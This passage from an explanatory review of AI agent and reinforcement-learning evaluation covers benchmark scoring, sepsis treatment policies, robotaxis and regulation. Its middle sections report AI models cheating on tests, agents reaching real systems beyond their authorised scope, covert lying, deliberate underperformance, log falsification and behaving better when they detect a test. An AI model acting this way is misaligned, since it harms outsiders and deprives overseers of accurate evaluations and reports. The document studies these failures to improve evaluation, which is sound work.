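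Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds in about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that it reports higher confidence for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5. An agent that succeeds in 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check.

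Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The agent with the highest average success rate in the tracker, 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54. A company that sent that agent's least confident answers to a person for review would catch few more mistakes than by picking answers at random.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This conclusion depends partly on how they define reliability. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds every time is far more useful, but its outcome consistency hasn't changed. Robustness also makes up a third of the overall score, and many agents were already close to the maximum on it. Pass^k would show more of the improvement, because it counts only consistent success.

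The researchers also anticipate the opposite objection, that reliability will improve on its own as models become more capable. They answer that this is true only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and current agents are far from that. The comparison of Agents A and B supports their answer, since it shows that agents with equal averages can have very different patterns of failure. The evidence about particular models is weaker. The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, and if an agent with an 80% success rate nearly always passes or fails the same ones, the standard error of that rate is about eight percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark.

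### How scoring determines the result

They used only 26 tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50, including wrong answers in the scoring key and ambiguous instructions. If every error had caused a correct attempt to fail, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. Removing the faulty tasks significantly raised measured accuracy. It also improved calibration, because agents were no longer penalized for being confident in correct answers.

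OpenAI's audits in 2026 found faulty test cases in widely used coding benchmarks too. Models score too low when a test rejects correct programs and too high when it accepts broken ones. Such errors can also change which model ranks first, if one model happens to write programs in the form the test requires.

Even a scoring program that works as intended can miss some of an agent's mistakes. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the correct one and look for required information in the agent's messages. They note that an agent can pass after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules. In ThinkingBox, only 30 of the 507 tasks check the agent's final message. In the others, an agent could update the records correctly, tell the customer something false and still pass.

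These gaps matter more when developers also train on the checks. Microsoft's researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B further on tasks outside the benchmark, using ThinkingBox's checks as the reward. According to the *ThinkingBox* post, the number of benchmark tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. (The paper reports a pass^20 of 10.9% for the original model, or about 55 tasks, so the two sources seem to count differently.) The gain on new tasks suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular tasks. But training and testing used the same kind of check, so the result can't show whether the model also improved at things the checks ignore.

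The choice of scoring rule mattered most in METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, reports a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It calculated the time horizon in three ways.

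| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Every row uses the same model and the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual method, measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules, but may understate what it could do if it didn't cheat. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score, which is little evidence that it can do the work the task was meant to represent. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It also makes the results misleading if the remaining attempts aren't typical, as would happen if the model cheated mostly when honest work was too hard.

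METR considered none of the figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that this didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

When no program can check the outcome, a person or another model has to judge it. Rabanser and colleagues used a model to identify safety violations, and acknowledge that this creates its own reliability problems. An evaluator can, however, correct such scores with a random sample of human labels. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the ranking of agents can change with the judge, the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the software that runs them.

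### When the test environment is not what its designers believe

A result can be wrong even when the scoring is correct if the agent has access to something the designers overlooked. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025) reported that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving its tasks. The leaderboard's Princeton team later audited its own software for running the GAIA benchmark and found that agents could find the answers in a file stored alongside the task and in copies of the benchmark on the web. File paths also contained the benchmark's name, which revealed to the agent that it was being tested.

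The audit also found faults that lowered scores. For example, a missing software component made the agent fail every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet. The team fixed these problems and updated its results. Readers could not have learned from the success rate alone that some successes came from copied answers and some failures from missing software.

More serious cases followed in 2026, when agents in several supposedly isolated evaluations reached real systems. The best-known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The designers wrongly assumed that the test environment kept the agents from affecting anyone outside it.

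Such an error exposes outsiders to the risk of whatever the agent does, so the trial is no longer a safe substitute for deployment. The results also come from a different environment than the one in the evaluation plan, so the score doesn't answer the original question. Evaluators therefore need evidence that a test environment is isolated before they run a capable agent in it, just as they need evidence that a simulator predicts real results before they rely on it.

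OpenAI responded partly by building a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released products, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. This is a large improvement on a type of failure that had caused real harm. But 100 attempts without a violation, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%. The test is also modelled on one incident, so it covers only similar situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

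### Models that can tell they are being tested

The system card also advises reading such results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A language model's inputs may reveal that it is being tested, and its behaviour can change as a result, whereas a robot arm or a sepsis policy responds to its inputs in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

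Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases where it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% of those where it does. If it recognises 80% of test cases, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it suspects a test in 5% of cases in ordinary use, the rate there will be about 9.6%. Unlike the changes in patients or equipment discussed earlier, this difference between test and use arises from the test itself.

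Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, measured how often models' written reasoning mentions being evaluated. Such mentions rose from 2.0% to 20.6% of samples between an early and a late version of a model from one experimental training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

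The same study tested whether this awareness affects behaviour by changing what OpenAI's o3 model wrote about being evaluated. Reasoning about being evaluated made the model less likely to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. In the study's main result, a form of safety training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but it also roughly doubled how often the model mentioned being evaluated, from 2.3% to 4.5%. Some of the reduction may therefore occur only in tests.

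In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined the same training run more closely. The rise to 20.6% occurred on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On tests of engineering ability, the model never mentioned that its alignment might be under test. A broader kind of reasoning, about how a task is graded or who might be watching, increased on both kinds of test.

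Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better, so an evaluator can't assume that the real rate of bad behaviour is higher than the measured one. In one question-and-answer test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. Between the end of this training and the released version of o3, reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring low, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

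Another scenario, which tested whether the model would falsify a log, shows the limits of relying on written reasoning. Over the same period, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI's researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

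Other researchers therefore measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, whether or not it mentions one unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides a way to do this for many existing benchmarks, and describes an earlier study with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models in that study scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* stresses that this ability is separate from how often models think about being tested and act on it, which is harder to measure.

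*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity, with a score above 0.7. A classifier could do this by detecting differences in style that don't affect behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and treats detecting a test, reacting to its format and changing safety-related behaviour as separate questions. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

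### Building tests from real usage

One response is to make tests more like ordinary use. To compare its test scenarios with real use, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) collected records of its own staff using a coding agent. The comparison helps to show whether a model recognises a test from its artificial surroundings or from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that recognition from the task may be unavoidable. Many of the risks concern high-stakes tasks for which nobody yet uses these models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the surroundings are.

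*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's Deployment Simulation. Researchers take recent real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often these replies show some undesired behaviour and use this to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is in use, OpenAI can check the forecast by making the same measurements on real traffic. Few of the methods for hospitals or robots allow such a quick check.

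Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports OpenAI's figures for how often GPT-5.2 classified its situation as a test. The rate was 99.72% in an existing evaluation, 5.12% in Deployment Simulation and about 5.38% in real use, where that classification was wrong. The close match between the last two is good evidence that the simulated conversations don't look like tests, but showing that the forecasts of bad behaviour are accurate requires comparing them with behaviour after release.

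The method also shares a limitation with off-policy evaluation. The earlier part of each conversation reflects the old model's replies and how people responded to them, so a new model that steers conversations differently will meet situations that aren't in the records. Evaluating a single reply also can't show how the new model's errors build up over a long task.

Outside evaluators don't have a company's private conversations, which is a more basic problem. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public collections of chats could replace private ones. Reweighting the public chats could correct for a different mix of users and tasks, but not for kinds of conversation that people never make public.

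## From a performance estimate to a decision to deploy

Suppose a policy succeeds in 85 of 100 trial episodes, and current practice succeeds 80% of the time. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the policy's success rate is 78% to 92%. Because the interval includes 80%, the trial hasn't shown that the policy is better. A policy with an 80% success rate would have about a 13% chance of succeeding in at least 85 of 100 episodes. With the same observed rate, the interval would exclude 80% after about 200 episodes.

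The evidence is weaker if the 80% for current practice is also an estimate. With 100 episodes each for the policy and current practice, the interval for the five-point difference is about −5.5 to +15.5 points. If the 80% comes from an earlier year or another hospital, the difference may be due to the patients rather than the policy.

The result can still justify limited use. At the low end of the interval, the policy's success rate is two points below that of current practice. If that were the true difference, a hospital that used the policy for 500 of its next 10,000 patients would have about 10 extra failures, compared with 200 if it used the policy for everyone. If the hospital chose the 500 at random, it could also estimate the difference in success rates with a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is usually enough to detect a five-point improvement.

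This reasoning assumes that the 100 episodes were real and resembled ordinary use. If the 85% estimate came from past records instead, it could be biased by more than its interval allows, and a safer next step would be to record the policy's recommendations without acting on them.

### Setting a limit on harm

A policy can perform better on average while causing serious harm more often, so a release rule also needs a maximum acceptable rate of harm. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for buyers who receive a policy as sealed software. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a set safety budget. Including missed goals prevents a policy from looking safe merely because it ends every episode immediately.

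The buyer accepts the policy only if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is no higher than a threshold, the highest failure rate the buyer will tolerate. The confidence level is how sure the buyer wants to be that the policy meets that threshold. With a threshold of 5% and 90% confidence, a policy passes after 45 episodes without a failure, 77 with one failure or 105 with two. At 95% confidence, it needs 59 episodes without a failure. Statistics can't determine whether 5% is acceptable. A failure rate tolerable for a warehouse robot that drops boxes would be far too high for a drug pump.

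GS and colleagues tested the rule in simulation, adding different amounts of noise to the policy's observations and actions to map the conditions in which the policy was acceptable. If a buyer certifies each combination of noise levels separately with 90% confidence, about ten of every 100 combinations with failure rates just above the threshold could pass by chance.

### Releasing on a lower bound

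One position is that a team should release a policy when a high-confidence lower bound on its value exceeds the value of current practice. The team can fix this rule in advance, and if the assumptions behind the bound hold, the rule limits the chance of releasing a worse policy. In the opening example, the policy would fail at 95% confidence, where the one-sided lower bound is 79.1%, and pass at 90%, where it is 80.4%. The team therefore has to choose the confidence level before seeing the result.

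The main objection is that the bound allows only for random error. A dispute over the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis agent, illustrates the problem. Critics led by Jeter found that, as in Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, a policy of never giving either drug usually got a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that only the healthiest patients match the no-drug policy. They argued that their agent couldn't have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave on average.

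But the fact that the agent recommended higher doses doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched its choices were typical. In 237 of the model's 750 patient states, at most 5% of the recorded decisions matched the agent's choice, so each matching decision there would have an importance weight of at least 20.

Komorowski and colleagues reported that their model of patients predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, close to the actual 22.5%. This match shows that the model can reproduce the results of the policy that generated its data, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can predict the results of a policy that makes different decisions.

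Supporters of the rule can respond by requiring the lower bound to exceed the performance of current practice by a margin that allows for bias. A sensitivity analysis can help set that margin.

### Using records only to choose what to trial

Another position is that estimates from records should only decide which policies go on to a prospective trial. Analysing records is inexpensive, puts no patient at risk, and can expose policies that recommend dangerous doses. A randomised trial can then measure the benefit without confounding.

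Performance estimates based on patient records can be unstable. *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Results varied significantly with the evaluation measure and how researchers defined the problem, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones. Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician to recommend sepsis treatments, described it in 2019 as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and called for prospective testing.

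However, an unreliable score may filter out the best candidate. Trials are also slow, so the policy or patient care may have changed by the time the results arrive. Defenders can answer that wrongly discarding a policy only forgoes a possible benefit, while wrongly releasing one harms patients who would otherwise have received standard care.

Some fields have intermediate steps. The diabetes simulator that Frost and colleagues used is accepted as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of automatic insulin delivery. Researchers can move to trials more easily in digital health, where a bad action is often just an unwelcome phone notification. Gazi and colleagues cite five recent publications on clinical trials in which reinforcement learning showed promise for personalising digital health support. But only three of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had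 tested a policy in a prospective human trial.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Supporters of this approach argue that several weak sources of evidence combined can justify a decision that no single source could.

Festor, Jia and colleagues began such an assessment of the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) by defining four hazards in sepsis treatment. They used these to identify unsafe situations in which to restrict the agent's choices. On past records, the original agent made fewer hazardous recommendations than doctors for three of the four hazards, and the difference for the fourth wasn't statistically significant. The comparison covered decisions that experts considered hazardous and didn't measure harm to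 patients.

The University of York's post about this work, *Rewards and reprimands*, says the approach suits any reinforcement learning system whose undesirable behaviour researchers can define. The approach therefore offers little protection against hazards nobody has thought of.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and other reliability researchers have developed, is a way to combine such evidence with test results. The evaluator states only a limited prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates consistent with that belief. If a is the failure rate in the prior belief, c is the evaluator's confidence in it, and b is the higher rate that the evaluator wants to rule out, the confidence after n trials without a failure is at least

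c(1 − a)ⁿ / [c(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If an evaluator is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000 (c = 0.9, a = 1/10,000), the conservative method needs about 830 trials without a failure to reach 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000 (b = 1/1,000). The usual calculation, which uses no prior evidence, needs about 3,000. But if the evaluator starts with only 50% confidence, the conservative method needs about 3,300, so the saving depends on having good reasons for the initial 90%.

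Critics object that the initial confidence is a matter of judgement, and that evidence which looks independent may share an error. Two independent checks that each have a 10% chance of missing a hazard will both miss it 1% of the time, but if they rely on the same faulty records, both could miss it 10% of the time. Supporters reply that writing the argument down at least makes these assumptions explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. This benefit is lost if the developer writes the argument and nobody independent reviews it.

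### Relying on limits, people and fallbacks

A team can also reduce how much it needs to trust the policy. Software can block extreme doses, a doctor can review each recommendation, and a simpler controller can take over when something goes wrong. The policy can then be useful even if nobody can show it is safe on its own.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested human review in a simulated ward. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors examined six simulated patients and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe.

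Doctors said they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended treatment automatically for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe recommendations, they would either stop the treatment or ask for a senior opinion. A researcher playing a nurse tried to change their minds, but only 5% of the attempts succeeded.

Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are unsafe and doctors respond at these rates. They would stop most of the unsafe ones and accept the rest, which make up 0.34% of all recommendations. They would also stop about 17 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Human review would therefore reduce the harm from bad advice but also remove much of the benefit from good advice.

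Review may work less well in practice than it did in this study. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the researchers say they may have overestimated how often doctors would intervene. The doctors also had no time limit. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which gave the doctors more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one bad recommendation a month. They looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations for it or return to the patient's chart.

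Doctors may also follow only advice they already agree with. In a small set of interviews about the AI Clinician, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024, *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*) found that doctors and nurses favoured advice that matched their own views and otherwise tended to consult a colleague. If staff use a system this way, it will rarely cause harm or improve treatment.

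Limits and fallbacks involve a similar trade-off. A limit that keeps the policy close to current practice also blocks improvements. A fallback such as switching off a drug pump may be safe for one patient and fatal for another, so the team has to test what happens after the policy stops.

### From shadow mode to wider use

These positions can be combined by releasing a policy in stages and allowing it more influence as evidence accumulates.

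| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the policy runs on live data, but nobody acts on its output | Missing inputs, delays, crashes, extreme recommendations and disagreement with staff | What would have happened if staff had followed the policy |
| Advice: staff see the recommendations and decide | Whether staff understand, follow or override the policy | The policy's effect, if staff choose when to follow it |
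| A small randomised share | The average effect on those cases, and common harms | Rare harms and the effects of full-scale use |
| Wider use | Rarer harms, later outcomes and reactions from the surroundings | The benefit over current practice, unless some cases still receive it |

Shadow mode never tests a sequence of the policy's own decisions, however long it lasts. Suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor at 08:00, but the doctor waits. At noon, the policy makes its next recommendation for a patient who has gone four hours without the drug, which would not have happened if the doctor had followed the first recommendation.

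At the advice stage, comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with those whose doctors rejected it reintroduces confounding, because doctors may reject the advice mainly for patients with unusual problems, who would have done worse anyway. Showing doctors the advice for a random subset of patients avoids this, but doctors who learn from the advice may also treat their other patients differently. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but leaves far fewer independent units.

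The AI Clinician's developers at Imperial College London planned to take the early stages in order. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the system would first run in shadow mode, with its results hidden from the doctors on duty, and later show them its recommendations. Imperial's protocol, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, describes an observational study in four intensive-care units to check whether the software worked reliably in real time.

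ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* reports that the XP1 study presented batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians. The next study, XP2, would run the system at the bedside in four units, with 64 participants, including doctors and patients. It would record technical faults, organ function, deaths, whether doctors agreed with the suggested doses and whether they would change their prescriptions. Without a comparison group, it couldn't show whether the system saved lives. Even if there were no serious errors in 64 patients, the true error rate could still be almost 5%. The team described XP2 as preparation for a large randomised trial.

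Syfrah (2023), a copy of the registry entry, lists a planned start in February 2023 and completion in June. The entry was last updated in February 2023 and its status is unknown, so these dates don't show that the study took place. Neither XP1 nor XP2 appears to have published results on patient outcomes.

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes a pre-deployment "Clinician Turing Test", in which clinicians try to distinguish an AI system's treatment recommendations from real clinicians' decisions. The test could expose absurd recommendations, but a policy that simply copied doctors would pass without improving care, and a better policy might fail because its decisions were recognisably different.

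### Detecting a decline in live results

After release, a hospital may want to check the results every week. This requires a sequential test, as in robot trials, because 50 evenly spaced checks with an ordinary test at the 5% level would have about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm.

Suppose 20% of episodes normally end in failure, and the hospital wants an alarm if the rate rises to 30%. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 after each failure and by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 after each success. It raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the failure rate stays at 20%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in 20, however often staff check. If the rate is 30% from the start, the alarm goes off after about 110 episodes on average.

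This version is slow to detect a decline that comes later, because the score shrinks while the policy performs well. After 1,000 patients at the normal rate, the alarm would typically take another 1,000 at the higher rate to trigger. A common variant, CUSUM, never lets the score fall below 1, so it detects late declines much faster. But it will eventually give a false alarm, so the hospital has to decide how often it can tolerate one.

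Late outcomes delay the alarm further. At ten patients a day, the hospital treats 110 patients in 11 days. But if the outcome is survival after 90 days, the alarm comes around day 101, after the policy has treated 1,010 patients. If the failure rate is ten percentage points above normal, that means about 100 extra deaths instead of 11.

The hospital also can't count outcomes as they arrive, because it learns of a death immediately but can't record a 90-day survival until day 90. Early data would therefore overstate the death rate. The hospital should compare patients at the same point after treatment. It can also watch for faster signals, such as dangerously low blood pressure or frequent overrides, but these are only proxies for survival.

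An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to stop the policy and staff can take over. After two years of automatic dosing, a hospital's doctors may have had little practice choosing doses themselves. Before release, the team should decide who can stop the policy, what evidence would justify stopping it, and how patients will then receive care.

### The OVISS study and its critics

The evidence in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is much stronger than in most studies based on records. The researchers learned a rule for starting vasopressin from data on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then evaluated it on other patients from these hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. All the patients were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor.

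In the outside data, doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, and the learned rule recommended it for 87%. The rule also recommended starting it after a median of four hours in shock instead of five, and when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Using weighted importance sampling, the estimated reward was 31 points higher for the rule than for the doctors' decisions (95% interval 15 to 52). The reward combined deaths with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and other measurements, so this difference can't be converted into lives saved.

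The reported odds ratio for death of 0.81 compares patients whose treatment matched the rule with those whose treatment didn't, after adjustment for recorded differences. The researchers used an E-value to measure how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

R is the risk ratio, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here R = √(1/0.81) = 1.11, which gives E = 1.46. Murray and colleagues explain that a hidden factor could account for the whole effect if it were associated with vasopressin and with death by at least 46% each. For the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, the same formula gives 1.27. A factor of that strength could be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

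Such a factor is plausible because Kalimouttou and colleagues didn't have data on the source of infection, the microbes involved or how quickly doctors brought the source under control. Murray and colleagues add that the study lacked data on antibiotics.

The researchers looked for signs of confounding. For example, they tested whether following the rule appeared to change how deaths were split between odd-numbered and even-numbered time blocks, which no treatment should influence. This test could expose some errors in the analysis, but not a hidden difference in severity that raised deaths equally in both kinds of block.

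Murray and colleagues also object to the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison. One rule started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, though they consider 0.25 a more relevant threshold. Beating a rule that starts vasopressin so late doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary. Since the learned rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, an obvious comparison would be a rule that starts it early for nearly everyone.

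In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Lesnick, reviewing OVISS for other clinicians, calls it interesting but not practice-changing. Murray and colleagues do credit its external validation and many sensitivity analyses, and they note that some earlier studies support the idea that timing affects whether vasopressin helps.

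The findings justify a trial more than immediate use. The size of the trial would depend on how much of the apparent benefit is real. About 41% of the patients in the outside data died in hospital. If the rule reduced the odds of death by 19%, mortality would fall to about 36%, and a trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group for 80% power. If the benefit were closer to the 5% relative reduction in mortality found in earlier trials of vasopressin and related drugs, the trial would need about 9,000 patients in each group.

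### What driverless cars show about release

Driverless cars have been used much more in public. They are only partly a test of reinforcement learning, because developers also train them to imitate human drivers and combine learned components with programmed rules. But deciding when and how widely to release them is the same problem.

In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and other researchers working with the robotaxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel with benchmark crash rates for human drivers in the same areas. They reported 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries. Differences this large are hard to explain by chance, but they don't establish whether the cars also reduce deaths. At the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average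 only about 0.6 fatal crashes over that distance.

Much of the dispute is about the crash rates for human drivers. Companies have to report many minor robotaxi crashes, while human drivers often don't call the police after a crash. If a third of human injury crashes are missing from police records, a recorded rate of 2 per million miles means a true rate of 3. Researchers have to estimate the missing share. They also have to compare robotaxis and human drivers on similar roads, because city streets and motorways have different risks.

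Even with perfect records, people can disagree about which human drivers to compare with robotaxis. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars. That average is a reasonable benchmark for a city that wants fewer injuries overall, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional in a new car needs a different one. Waymo's involvement in the research is another reason for independent researchers to repeat the analysis.

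Regulators have found problems that an average crash rate can hide. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was meant to be the safe response after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, declaring its vehicles unsafe for public operation.

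In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles that December. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported repeated violations, including some after an earlier software fix. A fleet can have fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. A limit on each serious type of violation would catch this problem, which a limit on the overall crash rate might miss.

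### What rules require after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek advance approval for certain software changes through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the approved plan.

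Such a plan could cover retraining a sepsis policy every six months on new records, with fixed tests that each version must pass. Writing one for a policy that keeps learning at the bedside would be much harder, because the manufacturer would have to specify in advance how far the policy could change. Manufacturers with a plan must still report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days.

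The European Union's AI Act goes further on monitoring. Providers of high-risk systems will have to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's life. They will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone dies. Organisations that use the systems will also have to monitor them, and suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a serious risk. Most incidents involving AI in medical devices will still be reported under the existing device rules. Road vehicles are largely exempt from these duties because they have their own approval system.

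The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Neither the Act nor the FDA's guidance on change plans sets a general success rate that a policy must reach or a number of failures at which its owner must switch it off.
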